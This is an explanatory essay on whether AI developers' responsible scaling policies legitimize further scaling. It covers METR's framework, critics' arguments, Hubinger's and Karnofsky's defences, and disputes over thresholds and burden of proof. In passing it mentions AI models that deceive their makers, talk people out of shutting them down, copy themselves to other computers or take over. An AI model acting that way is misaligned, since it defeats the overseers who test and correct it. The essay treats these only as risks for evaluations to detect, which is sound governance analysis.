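# Do responsible scaling policies legitimize continued AI scaling?

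## What do responsible scaling policies promise, and what is the charge against them?

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI developer's statement of the safeguards it must have in place before it trains or releases models above given levels of ability. "Scaling" means making models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power and data. The safeguards include filters against misuse, limits on who may use a model, and protection of the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy and run. The policies deal with catastrophes, and the usual examples are a model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon and a model that causes destruction by acting on its own, against its makers' intentions.

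Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first company to do so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. A week later ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under its definition, an RSP specifies the level of AI capability that the developer "is prepared to handle safely with their current protective measures", and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up AI systems until those measures improve.

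Other developers followed under other names, and "safety framework" serves as the general term.

| Developer | Policy | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 2.0 in October 2024; 3.0 in February 2026; 3.4 in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 (beta) | Version 2 in April 2025; rewrite under way in August 2026 |
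| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | February 2025 and September 2025, among others |

All three policies are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI address legal duties, such as those in California's frontier AI law, in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that it included practices beyond what the law requires. The companies can change the policies when they choose. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

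### From test result to decision

According to METR, a good policy should answer five questions: which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe, or strongly might be; which protections the developer needs to contain the danger; how the developer will test for early warning signs; what it will do if the danger arrives before the protections are ready; and how outsiders can check that it follows the policy.

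For example, few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and the fear is that a language model could guide someone without it through the laboratory work. A policy therefore needs a line, called a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) draws it at models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

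The developer then tests its models for that ability, using what are called evaluations. If a model falls clearly short of the line, the developer carries on as before. If the model has reached it, METR's version of the example requires two safeguards. First, the developer must use monitoring, restrictions on use or very reliable training to refuse, so that no user inside or outside the company can get the model's help with a weapon. Second, the developer's security must be strong enough that it is confident nobody can steal the weights and run the model without those restrictions.

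What the developer must do next depends on which safeguards it has. If it cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can prevent misuse but not theft, it must protect the weights as well as it can, and must not develop more models with such abilities until its security is sufficient. If it can prevent both, it may keep deploying the model. METR thought this last outcome desirable because the same knowledge of biology would probably be very useful in medical research.

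So a developer that crosses a threshold has to stop only if the required safeguards are not yet in place. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that a model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability for the first time, the company's framework required stronger safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause when safeguards are not ready perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. METR also allowed for an indefinite pause. If a model had the potential to cause human extinction, or to automate AI research and so hasten such a situation, adequate protection might require major advances in basic science, and a developer might commit to halting until those advances came.

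METR acknowledged two weaknesses from the start. The first is that the policies work only if evaluations catch dangerous abilities in time, and METR wrote that the science of evaluation was very new and success was not assured. The second is that a careful developer may stop while careless ones continue. For that case METR proposed an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer that had exhausted other ways of restraining its rivals, including intensive lobbying for regulation, might continue if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic went further when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping its commitment to the full set of safeguards regardless of what competitors do.

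### The charge

The critics are mainly people who want AI development paused. Their charge is that such policies legitimize the very activity they regulate. Laid out step by step, it is a claim about cause and effect with four links:

1. By publishing a policy, a developer presents the risk from more capable AI as manageable.
2. Developers, the public and officials come to see further scaling as acceptable.
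3. The pressure to stop falls.
4. Developers build more dangerous systems than they otherwise would.

Critics who say developers present the risk as manageable can find support in what developers publish. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels", which may well suggest to readers that such measures are available. In 2023 Anthropic described solving safety problems as "a means of unlocking further scaling". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected the idea that AI carries fixed odds of disaster. He wrote that people can change the size of the risk, so the question was how to build AI as well as whether to build it. Someone who wants a halt will suspect that the question of whether to build it is no longer being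 considered.

But METR also conveyed the opposite message in its 2023 text, warning that some capabilities would need protections very far from anything achievable today. Quotations cannot show which message readers take away. That calls for an experiment in which some people read a policy, others do not, and both groups then estimate the danger.

Showing that the policies made scaling more acceptable requires separate evidence for each audience. Surveys could show whether members of the public who know of the policies are more willing to let development continue. These people may also follow AI news more closely, however, and only randomly assigning who learns about the policies would rule out that explanation. For officials, the best evidence would be a minister or legislator who gives the policies as a reason to allow further scaling. For developers, it would be employees who had doubts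 about building such systems but whom the policy persuaded to stay and build them. The spread of the idea does not by itself show that it increased acceptance. The British government advocated "responsible capability scaling" in 2023, and Anthropic welcomed it, but the government may not have thought scaling unacceptable before then.

It is harder to show that the policies reduced pressure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Counting protests, petitions or bills before and after September 2023 would not show it. AI models became far more capable over the same years, which by itself would tend to raise alarm, so pressure could have grown even if the policies reduced it. The best direct evidence would be a record of somebody dropping a stricter measure because the policies seemed to make it unnecessary. Without such a record, one can turn to studies from other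 fields of whether a weak measure lowers support for a strong one, an effect known as crowding out. Those studies are evidence about a general tendency, and applying it to AI needs a separate argument.

Even if critics proved that the policies reduced pressure, this would matter only if the lost pressure could have stopped or slowed someone. If no company or government was close to halting, the policies didn't deprive the pause movement of anything it could have achieved at the time, though they may have set it back later. Critics need to identify at least one occasion when a halt was plausibly achievable. They also need to subtract any delays to training and deployment that the policies themselves caused.

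The charge requires every link to hold. If, for illustration, each of the four links has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of about 24 per cent. The charge would still deserve to be taken seriously, because the outcome may be a catastrophe. In practice, each effect can also be small or large instead of simply present or absent. But because every link matters, strong evidence about how the policies sound, which is the easiest kind to collect, cannot replace evidence about what anyone did.

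### Why the charge does not depend on broken promises

A separate and more familiar complaint, often made by the same people, is that companies weaken their commitments or fail to keep them.

A developer could keep every promise in its policy and still draw the critics' objection. Suppose it tests each model on time and finds that one can help with biological weapons. By then its filters and security meet the stated standard, so it releases the model and starts training a stronger one. The critics object to this sequence because each orderly passage through a threshold makes the next one look routine. A developer with a perfect record would probably reassure people more than one caught cheating. A law that forced companies to honour their policies would answer the complaint about broken promises, but on the critics' account it might make matters worse by adding the approval of the state.

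However, the charge assumes, without stating it in its four links, that substantial risk remains even when a developer meets every requirement. This could be because the tests miss things, the thresholds are too high, or nobody yet knows how to control the systems. The charge needs this assumption because "more dangerous systems" can mean systems with more dangerous abilities or systems that pose more danger even with working safeguards, and only the second is clearly bad. If the safeguards reduced the remaining risk to a level that the people exposed to it would accept, the policies would make scaling look acceptable because it was, and critics would have little to object to. Some defenders also worry that substantial risk would remain, so they cannot defend the policies by arguing that the safeguards make scaling acceptably safe.

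### The defenders' chain

That other ground is a chain running the opposite way:

1. By publishing a threshold, a developer concedes that there are circumstances in which it ought to stop.
2. Employees, the public and officials come to see stopping as a normal part of AI development, and gain a standard to which they can hold the company.
3. When a test shows a dangerous ability and the safeguard is missing, the pressure to stop rises, since people who disagreed about forecasts now have a result in front of them.
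4. Developers or governments stop where they would otherwise have gone on.

METR hoped the policies would win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, because each group should expect the tests to prove it right. It saw the voluntary policies as practice for something stricter, a way to work out tests and procedures that auditors and regulators could later impose. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023), who works at Anthropic, called the idea "evaluation-gated scaling" and said that enacting good policies was basically necessary as a first step.

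This chain needs the same kind of evidence as the critics' does, and it can fail at as many steps. The thresholds must be clear enough for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed one. Someone must use them against a reluctant developer. Most importantly, they must make a developer stop when stopping is against its interests and it would otherwise have continued.

Defenders can cite several events from late 2026. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had raised the safety and security standards it required before training, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He also called for a law letting regulators block the training of models they judged too risky, which is roughly the path from voluntary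 practice to binding rule that METR had sketched. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and said it would be better to forgo superintelligent AI than to risk losing control of the future, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

A critic can read the same events the other way. Anthropic set a month for resuming after its delay, and a short, well-publicised wait may be what makes the next model acceptable. It is also unclear how much of either company's conduct came from its policy and how much from a year of security incidents and political attention.

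Part of the dispute is about what to compare the policies with. METR claimed that good policies, if widely adopted, would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe relative to "business as usual". In October 2023, after readers objected, it edited its text to avoid suggesting that conditional pauses would be a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could reliably achieve one. Someone can believe that the policies are better than nothing and also that they are the obstacle to a halt.

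"You may continue if the safeguards are ready" and "you must stop unless the safeguards are ready" are nearly the same rule, so the remaining disagreement is about how people will react to it. Critics expect people to read it as permission, while defenders expect them to read it as a prohibition. Both could be right about different audiences. A policy might reassure legislators while strengthening the position of a company's own safety staff, and the net effect would depend on which group had more power to bring about a stop.

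## Are these policies pauses with conditions attached?

The idea that these policies are a kind of pause comes from a 2023 argument among people who mostly agreed that advanced AI could end in catastrophe but disagreed about what to ask for. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading developers carried on. Anthropic and METR published their texts in September. On 6 October, Amodei explained Anthropic's policy on a podcast and described two extremes, building as fast as possible and simply stopping. He said he had some sympathy for stopping, but that it did not make much sense to him either.

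In mid-October Hubinger answered the pause campaign with *RSPs are pauses done right*, and a long dispute followed in the comments. On 24 October Leahy and Alfour (2023) accused supporters of the policies of hiding their beliefs, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. The British government's AI Safety Summit opened on 1 November, so both sides had governments in mind as well as each other.

Hubinger declared his interests at the top of his post. He worked at Anthropic, where he studied deliberately misaligned models, and he had helped draft the company's policy. Before joining Anthropic, he spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders were among the few people publicly calling for a complete stop.

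### The resumption condition

Hubinger's central argument is that anyone who asks for a pause, as opposed to a permanent stop, thinks development may restart at some point and must therefore have a resumption condition in mind, meaning something a developer has to show before it continues. Hubinger wrote that they should campaign to get that condition into the policies. Someone who thinks developers should wait until they can prove that a model isn't deceiving them, for example, can ask for a rule that says so. A company or a government can adopt such a rule, whereas he thought neither knew how to respond to a demand for a pause that names no condition.

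Someone who wants a pause but has no condition for resuming wants a stop. Hubinger sympathised with that position but thought a stop was not yet realistic, because it would require companies and governments to give up value they already have. A policy whose strictest rules apply to future models requires them to give up only what they might gain later, and people agree to that more easily. He thought the best way to achieve even a stop was through a policy with thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet.

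Hubinger's plan starts with companies voluntarily adopting responsible scaling policies. While models are fairly weak, the plan relies mostly on capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers. Hubinger thought developers could already run these reliably if they gave the model extra training to bring out its full ability. Nobody could yet run a reliable safety evaluation, which tests whether a model would try, for instance whether it would ever talk people out of shutting it down. So he wanted every policy to admit that nobody knew how to show that a model capable of taking over was safe, and to leave that part explicitly blank.

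Governments then turn the companies' system into law. Hubinger argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80 per cent of the firms have committed to a standard and the other 20 per cent are charging ahead. Meanwhile, researchers work out how to test whether a developer understands its model well enough to rule out deception, and governments write that test into the law. A developer whose model might be capable of takeover can pass by solving enough of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Otherwise, the law blocks it from scaling, and it has to move people and money from scaling to interpretability.

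Hubinger offered this as one way things could go well, and did not expect it to happen by default. Only Anthropic had a policy at the time. He wanted campaigners to press other companies to adopt one, to demand outside auditors so that no company could run its tests half-heartedly, and to get governments to impose something stricter. Under this plan, the firmest block on scaling comes last, through law. The voluntary policies matter mainly because he expected them to make that law more likely, whereas critics expect them to make it less likely.

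### What may developers do in the meantime?

Hubinger had written that nobody liked or was advocating the six-month pause. A reader replied that they were very willing to defend it. Hubinger asked how much longer than six months it should last, and when it would end. The reader conceded that the criteria for ending it, once worked out, might well resemble a responsible scaling policy, but still wanted a moratorium until internationally acceptable policies were in place.

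I think this exchange locates the real disagreement.

Two people can agree on the same condition for resuming scaling and still disagree about what developers may do until it is met. Under a policy like Hubinger's, developers keep scaling until a test shows that they have reached the threshold, whereas under a moratorium they stop now. Such a policy can therefore include the resumption condition a pause campaigner wants without requiring the immediate stop they also want.

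The same reader worried that the policies "bake in (and legitimise)" the assumptions that scaling below the thresholds carries only a trivial risk of human extinction, and that models will trigger the tests a substantial time before they can destroy humanity.

Hubinger was happy to accept the first. He said he would be very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial risk of extinction. If it did, he thought humanity had mostly lost already, because adequate regulation was nowhere near ready. The reader shared the intuition but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 per cent for each tenfold increase in computing power. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent risk means an expected 80 million deaths. Hubinger was right about the next generation, although humanity's survival is weak evidence against a 1 per cent risk.

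Hubinger found the second assumption harder. He thought dangerous abilities tend to rise together, which gives testers many early warnings but also means that several dangers could arrive at once. He proposed continuing to test during training and limiting how far a developer may scale beyond the last model it has shown to be safe. Anthropic's policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power or every three months, whichever came sooner. Another reader asked why the threshold was fourfold, since a model trained with three times GPT-4's computing power could then go untested for a while. Hubinger thought the method would work as long as abilities grew at least somewhat gradually.

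### Who has to prove what?

Threshold policies and pauses differ in who bears the burden of proof when evidence is missing. A threshold policy lets the developer continue if testers find no dangerous ability, while a pause makes the developer wait until it can show that continuing is safe. Critics feared that governments would copy the companies' version into law, so that developers could keep scaling until an auditor proved both that there was danger and that the safeguards were inadequate. One critic pointed out that other high-risk industries place the burden of proof on the company instead.

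A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *RSPs are pauses done right* said the open letter demanded a pause because of a race to run ever larger experiments without reasonable assurances of safety, not because of any particular capability. To the commenter, it mattered that the pause happened and that nobody lifted it without affirmatively demonstrating that the risk was gone. The commenter objected to the presumption that a pause would be temporary, because nobody may know how to make the next generation of systems safe, and it may not be possible. The competition that drives a company to scale also discourages it from pausing "until" it believes things are safe, and pushes it to resume sooner.

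Whether a rule requires evidence of danger or evidence of safety can matter even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose one in twenty new models is dangerous, and a test catches four out of five dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1 per cent. The developer can go on if the rule requires evidence of danger before stopping it, but if the rule requires evidence of safety, it can go on only if the regulator will accept that 1 per cent.

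One defender of Anthropic's policy agreed that the burden of proof probably belonged on those who want to scale, but thought that getting evidence of safety might in practice require the scaling that the rule forbids until that evidence exists.

Hubinger's plan shifts part of the burden of proof to developers. Testers have to find the danger in weaker models, but the developer has to show that it understands any model that might be capable of takeover, which is close to what the critics wanted. A critic observed that these stricter rules apply only if testers detect an ability and realise that it is dangerous, and that they can fail at either. Hubinger called this a serious concern but thought that testing for capabilities was mostly solved in theory and needed good execution. The critic thought this was an overstatement, because testers would have to draw out a model's abilities as well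 as anyone could later, and their assumptions might break down once the main danger came from the model itself.

### Conditions that nobody can yet write down

Hubinger complained that the pause campaign was vague. One commenter suggested lifting a pause once scientists have a much clearer idea of how to build general AI without a large risk of extinction. The commenter said a pause had to stay vague for technical reasons, because nobody could yet turn that condition into a benchmark.

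Another commenter thought that demanding concrete proposals too early could do harm, because people would measure whatever was easiest to measure. In the commenter's example, neuroscientists record reaction times and brain activity while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, then describe the results as a finding about attention, though many of them admit privately that nobody really knows what attention is. A growing number of passed safety tests could likewise convince the public and AI researchers that they understood AI far better than they did.

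Hubinger replied that all this was consistent with his proposal, which used tests where people could trust them, and that he had been clear about where they could not. He also thought it unfair to criticise his plan for assuming a solution to an unsolved problem, since every account of how things go well has to do that. He invited critics to offer a better one. Another reader answered that people should be free to point out a hidden assumption without having an alternative ready. That objection applies less to Hubinger, who stated his assumption openly, than to a company policy that leaves such an assumption out.

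One suggestion for writing an unmeasurable condition into a policy was to require a test of whether the developer understood its model, and to count the test as valid only if, say, two out of three named outside researchers approved it. Hubinger feared that any test of understanding written at that point would be too easy to game, and preferred to leave the test explicitly blank. But this leaves open who will fill in the blank, and a company with a finished model waiting has a strong reason to choose a test it can pass.

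One commenter proposed asking companies to commit to a criterion they did not strongly expect to meet. If none agreed, that would show the policies were a way to avoid a pause. This is a fair test of Hubinger's title, because a company gives up very little by promising to stop under conditions it never expects to face.

### The ideal policy and the published one

In the best-known objection under Hubinger's post, a commenter accused the policies' supporters of a motte-and-bailey, which means enjoying the benefits of a bold claim and retreating to a more defensible one when challenged. The commenter argued that supporters described what a good policy could do, while companies got the credit for much weaker ones.

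The commenter thought a good policy would specify its tests and the consequences of each result. For example, a model that scored above 20 on a test of deception would not be developed further until it scored below 10 on another test. The commenter found little of this in Anthropic's 22-page policy. Its main commitments were to run unspecified evaluations at regular intervals, to improve security before building models that could help with biological weapons, and to define the next tier of danger, which Anthropic called AI Safety Level 4, once it had models at the level below. The commenter mainly feared that policymakers would get too favourable an impression of the policy.

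Another reader defended Anthropic by arguing that writing such a policy was a hard, unsolved problem and that nobody could have written much better commitments. The commenter largely agreed that the problem was unsolved, but argued that if nobody could write a good enough policy, supporters should be telling governments so, and that a pause might have to last for decades.

Hubinger answered that he was deliberately describing success, and that his post also listed ways the approach could fail. He was glad that people were pushing for stronger measures. He thought the policies were the most effective way he knew of to implement a pause, though not all that was needed. A reader pointed out that even the most effective known way might not work. Hubinger also shared the worry that companies would reinterpret their promises when keeping them mattered most, and cited it as one reason he wanted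 more public scrutiny.

In a related discussion of Anthropic's policy, a critic questioned whether "pause" was the right word. The critic could not imagine the policy stopping Anthropic if it wanted to continue, since it could complete its list of security measures and go ahead. A defender said this was intended, because it encourages a company to prepare its safeguards early. A prediction market at the time gave Anthropic a 35 per cent chance of pausing for at least a month over its security commitments, and the critic admitted that this made the commitment look somewhat firmer. If the market was roughly right, the commitment had some force, but that chance of a pause is far from what the campaigners were asking for.

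### The campaigners' reply

Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Alfour objected less to the wording of the policies than to the people who promoted them. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought a sane world would stop all progress towards artificial general intelligence. In their view, these people considered a stop infeasible, so they advocated something more achievable and avoided saying anything extreme that might reduce their influence. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even when every sentence was true, because it predictably led others to believe something false. They named Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI as the clearest exceptions.

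Their post also contains evidence about whether the policies reduced the pressure to stop. Leahy and Alfour reported that when they talked to politicians, investors and others about a moratorium, they heard many times that theirs was a minority view and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. They said AI companies countered them with METR's phrase "pragmatic middle ground" and Amodei's description of a moratorium as extreme. This is first-hand testimony about the effect the critics allege, but it comes from committed campaigners who named no politician and no measure that anyone had dropped. It supports the claim that the policies gave opponents of a pause an argument, but not that the argument changed a decision.

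A campaign called Control AI sent a truck around Parliament Square in London with the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". The truck also played a video of Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had set up the group that became METR, giving his high estimates of the chance of disaster. The campaign was anonymous at first but later named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as its director.

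Christiano replied under the post that he had never hidden his views. He wrote that he often said the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, but that this seemed costly and politically difficult and would probably require clearer evidence of danger. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he reported that people who knew more about policy than he did broadly expected responsible scaling policies to help efforts at effective regulation. He had advocated voluntary policies where the most likely alternative seemed to be less action. Campaigners would dispute that this was the alternative, since they thought a stop was unlikely partly because respected people kept calling it unrealistic.

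Ryan Greenblatt, who said he was friendly with many of the groups under attack, thought that Leahy and Alfour had failed to distinguish between different kinds of pause. He argued that stopping large training runs while chip production and research continued might achieve little, because developers could catch up quickly afterwards. Stopping chip production would do more but would be extremely difficult. Working out which pause would be better than well-implemented policies was therefore a technical problem. He guessed that such policies, if a regulator enforced them, could bring the risk of catastrophe below 5 per cent, partly by stopping development where necessary. Joe Collman asked what made him confident that the policies would trigger a stop.

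Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, cared much less about the type of pause. He preferred almost any proposal that would really halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI to the status quo. He agreed that details mattered, but thought that a proposal that worked at all had already met an extremely high standard. On this view, Hubinger's demand for a resumption condition comes too early, because the urgent task is to get developers to stop.

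Hubinger also commented under Leahy and Alfour's post that if he had a magic button that would stop all progress towards general AI for 50 years, he would press it. He still disagreed that people should publicly call for a pause, because he did not think a generic pause imposed by governments would be good policy. He compared it to climate change, where he thought scientists had helped by saying that the danger was real, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. So Hubinger and the campaigners both wanted AI development to stop, but they disagreed about whether asking for a stop made one more likely. Some readers also rejected the charge of dishonesty because, they argued, leaving something out is not lying. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the original post, called this objection disappointing.

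### Voluntary policies and enforced ones

At the start of 2025, a reviewer found *RSPs are pauses done right* mostly reasonable in retrospect, with one important exception. The reviewer thought it was wrong to call voluntary policies "pauses done right", because voluntary commitments seemed unlikely to make a company pause on its own until it had reached a broadly reasonable level of safety. The description could be roughly right for policies that governments enforced, ideally through international regulation. The reviewer still considered purely voluntary policies useful, at least if a company said openly when it would go ahead without being able to reach that level of safety.

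The reviewer also thought events had made Hubinger's plan look worse. It depended on most companies adopting good policies and governments then making them compulsory. The reviewer thought it unlikely that 80 per cent of companies would have a reasonable policy soon, and noted that even Anthropic had not yet added its requirements for AI Safety Level 4. Even if the companies did their part, the political climate made lasting regulation of American developers doubtful. The European Union's AI Act came closest, but the reviewer doubted it would last, because the EU had limited leverage over technology companies.

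Hubinger answered that his post had stressed regulation about as strongly as possible, since the second step in his account was for governments to build on the policies and make them law. The reviewer agreed that the post put a lot of weight on regulation, but objected that its title implied a conclusion that wasn't quite right. The reviewer also thought the post should have said directly that voluntary policies were unlikely to be enough.

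## Can a conditional pause unite people who disagree about the danger?

Hubinger's plan depended on wide support among companies and governments. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR to develop responsible scaling policies, explained most fully where that support might come from. In October 2023, he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately. He backed the policies anyway, because people who did not share his fears could accept them too.

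Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers have reason to check his argument closely, since both companies do better under a rule that lets them continue scaling below a threshold than under a halt. But he also said he wanted a halt, which would have hurt those interests more than the policies he promoted.

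### Why not ask for the pause he wanted?

Karnofsky thought that if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon, on roughly the existing path, the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) was somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent. He put the chance that AI would transform the world within a few years at more than 10 per cent, in which case he thought nobody could realistically prepare adequate protections in time.

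His ideal pause would cover general improvements in AI capability, the production of chips for large training runs, and algorithmic advances that would serve the same end. It would lift once scientists knew how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before developers went beyond that point. He thought this series of small advances and pauses could plausibly last for decades.

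He feared that campaigners would ask for this and get a partial pause. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Like Greenblatt, he worried that developers could catch up quickly after a ban that covered only large training runs, and he thought the international race might then be more intense. A badly designed rule might rely on developers to comply honestly, which would drive out the cautious ones and leave the rest to continue.

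He thought a pause would probably turn out well if American legislators banned training runs larger than those behind existing models, with broad public support and the implicit aim of waiting for a convincing way to limit the risk. He thought this even if enforcement was weak at first and there were no limits on chips. He thought a pause would be bad if it relied on patchily enforced executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn. He had little confidence in either judgement, but they explain why he cared so much about the breadth of support.

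Karnofsky described three groups who would not join a campaign for an immediate pause. Some people think the danger is far off or ridiculous. Others think it is real and close, but expect researchers to solve the problems in time, partly by studying more advanced models. A third group thinks the danger is real but perhaps small, and cares more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. Karnofsky argued that all of them should be able to accept a conditional pause. People could accept one condition for stopping without accepting that it is the only one, so they could revise the list later. He thought the most valuable step was to establish that the world needs to prepare for a pause.

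One reader replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause, which looked extreme mainly to industry insiders. Another doubted that this support would survive a pause on chip production, because it could effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia. If the first reader was right, a conditional pause matters more for persuading developers and officials than for persuading the public.

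### Christiano's tenfold estimate

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano estimated that a very good policy, effectively implemented, might cut the risk about tenfold. He thought a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered computing hardware would cut it further, but he didn't want such a pause to be the only option considered.

Christiano expected the policies to help regulation, but wrote that he would have significant reservations if he thought they made regulation harder. Proof that the policies crowd out regulation would therefore have weakened his case by his own standard. He also used the critics' verb, writing that the policies "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary".

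In the comments, a critic called the tenfold figure wild. The critic thought even nearly perfect tests would produce a pause of a few years at most, and forecast that a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60 to about 50 per cent. Christiano answered that his estimate assumed international regulation, and that very good policies would force a much longer pause if AI proved extremely hard to control. He said the standards had to identify more than 90 per cent of the cases that really were unsafe.

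A conditional pause depends on both the tests and the developers' responses to them. If the tests catch 90 per cent of the danger and developers always respond well enough to avert it, a tenth of the original risk remains, which matches Christiano's figure. If developers respond successfully only half the time, the 10 per cent that the tests miss and the 45 per cent that developers mishandle leave 55 per cent of the original risk. Christiano worried most about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

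Another reader pointed out that regulation had probably had very large effects on the safety of nuclear power, medicines and workplaces. The critic accepted the point, but raised their estimate of what strong AI regulation could achieve only from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25. Both people took catastrophe seriously and had thought about the same proposal. The tenfold estimate describes internationally enforced rules, so it doesn't apply to the documents that companies had published. Christiano said only that early policies such as Anthropic's reduced the risk meaningfully, and he had doubts about calling the result "responsible".

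### One commitment, two forecasts

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) calls rules of this kind "if-then commitments" and says they could be an "appealing compromise" between people who think a dangerous capability could arrive imminently and people who think it will take a very long time, if it comes at all. The first group would expect the commitments to lead to important safeguards soon, while the second would expect them to lead to little more than some testing.

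An invented example shows why a sceptic and a worrier might both sign a conditional pause. The sceptic gives a certain threshold a 5 per cent chance of being reached in the next few years, and the worrier gives it 80 per cent. If a pause would cost the industry 100 units, the sceptic expects the conditional version to cost only 5 on average, plus the cost of the tests. The worrier expects the same commitment to lead to a pause with 80 per cent probability. They can sign without settling their disagreement, and a wider gap between their forecasts makes agreement easier, because each believes the other has misjudged what they are signing.

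But people can be sceptical about different things. One sceptic may agree that a model able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would be intolerable, but doubt that such a model is coming. If it does come, that sceptic will want to pause. Another may think that even this model would pose little danger, because a terrorist would still need materials and a laboratory.

Suppose the second sceptic thinks a stop would bring 40 units of benefit and 100 units of harm, a net loss of 60, but values the compromise at 10 units because it quiets the demand for an immediate moratorium. At a 5 per cent chance of a stop, the expected loss is 3, so the sceptic signs. The sceptic wants to withdraw once the chance rises above about 17 per cent, because the expected loss then exceeds 10, and at 90 per cent it reaches 54.

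So the signatories could abandon the compromise as the threshold approaches, unless someone can hold them to it by then. Like Hubinger, Karnofsky looked to outside auditors and regulation to do this. He imagined that policymakers might be able to start writing such rules about two years later, in 2026.

### Disagreements that return near the threshold

To make "dangerous capability" precise, Karnofsky described an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model would count as dangerous if its advice gave this person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The ideal experiment would give such people laboratory equipment and the model and compare them with a group without the model, but nobody can run it because success would mean releasing the weapon.

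Developers therefore mostly use tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be able to guide someone through the whole process. The tests can settle disagreements while models are weak and there is little to disagree about, but the results become harder to interpret as models approach the threshold.

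Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when tests show a model getting close to the line. The buffer reassures the worrier but makes the policy less acceptable to the sceptic. If the tests raise a false alarm in one out of five cases where no model has crossed the line, the sceptic's estimate of the chance of a stop rises from 5 to 24 per cent. At that level, the second sceptic in the example would no longer support the conditional pause.

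The dispute over whether a model has crossed a threshold has already arisen. In *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform*, Greenblatt was quite sceptical that Anthropic could rule out that Claude Sonnet 4, and other models weaker than Opus 4, had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons, because he thought the available evidence and understanding were too weak.

People who distrust forecasts of rapid progress can read shared evidence even more differently. METR publishes a graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* discusses one critic, Witkin, who said people should change their minds by "zero" in response to the graph. Agreeing to a threshold based on it would not commit him to anything he considered meaningful.

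The two sides can also agree that a model has crossed a line but disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky proposed having specialist teams try to break through a model's restrictions, and certifying the restrictions only if the teams failed. But a failed attack shows only that those attackers did not succeed in the time they had. Karnofsky conceded that testers could probably never rule out a dangerous capability completely, and that the framework was unlikely to be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

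Some people worried about AI rejected the bargain for that reason. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) called for an international agreement to halt dangerous development, but left national AI safety institutes to decide when capabilities came too close to a loss of human control. One commenter objected that this postponed the crucial details of the supposed solution. A response in *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* summarised the same proposal as "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop".

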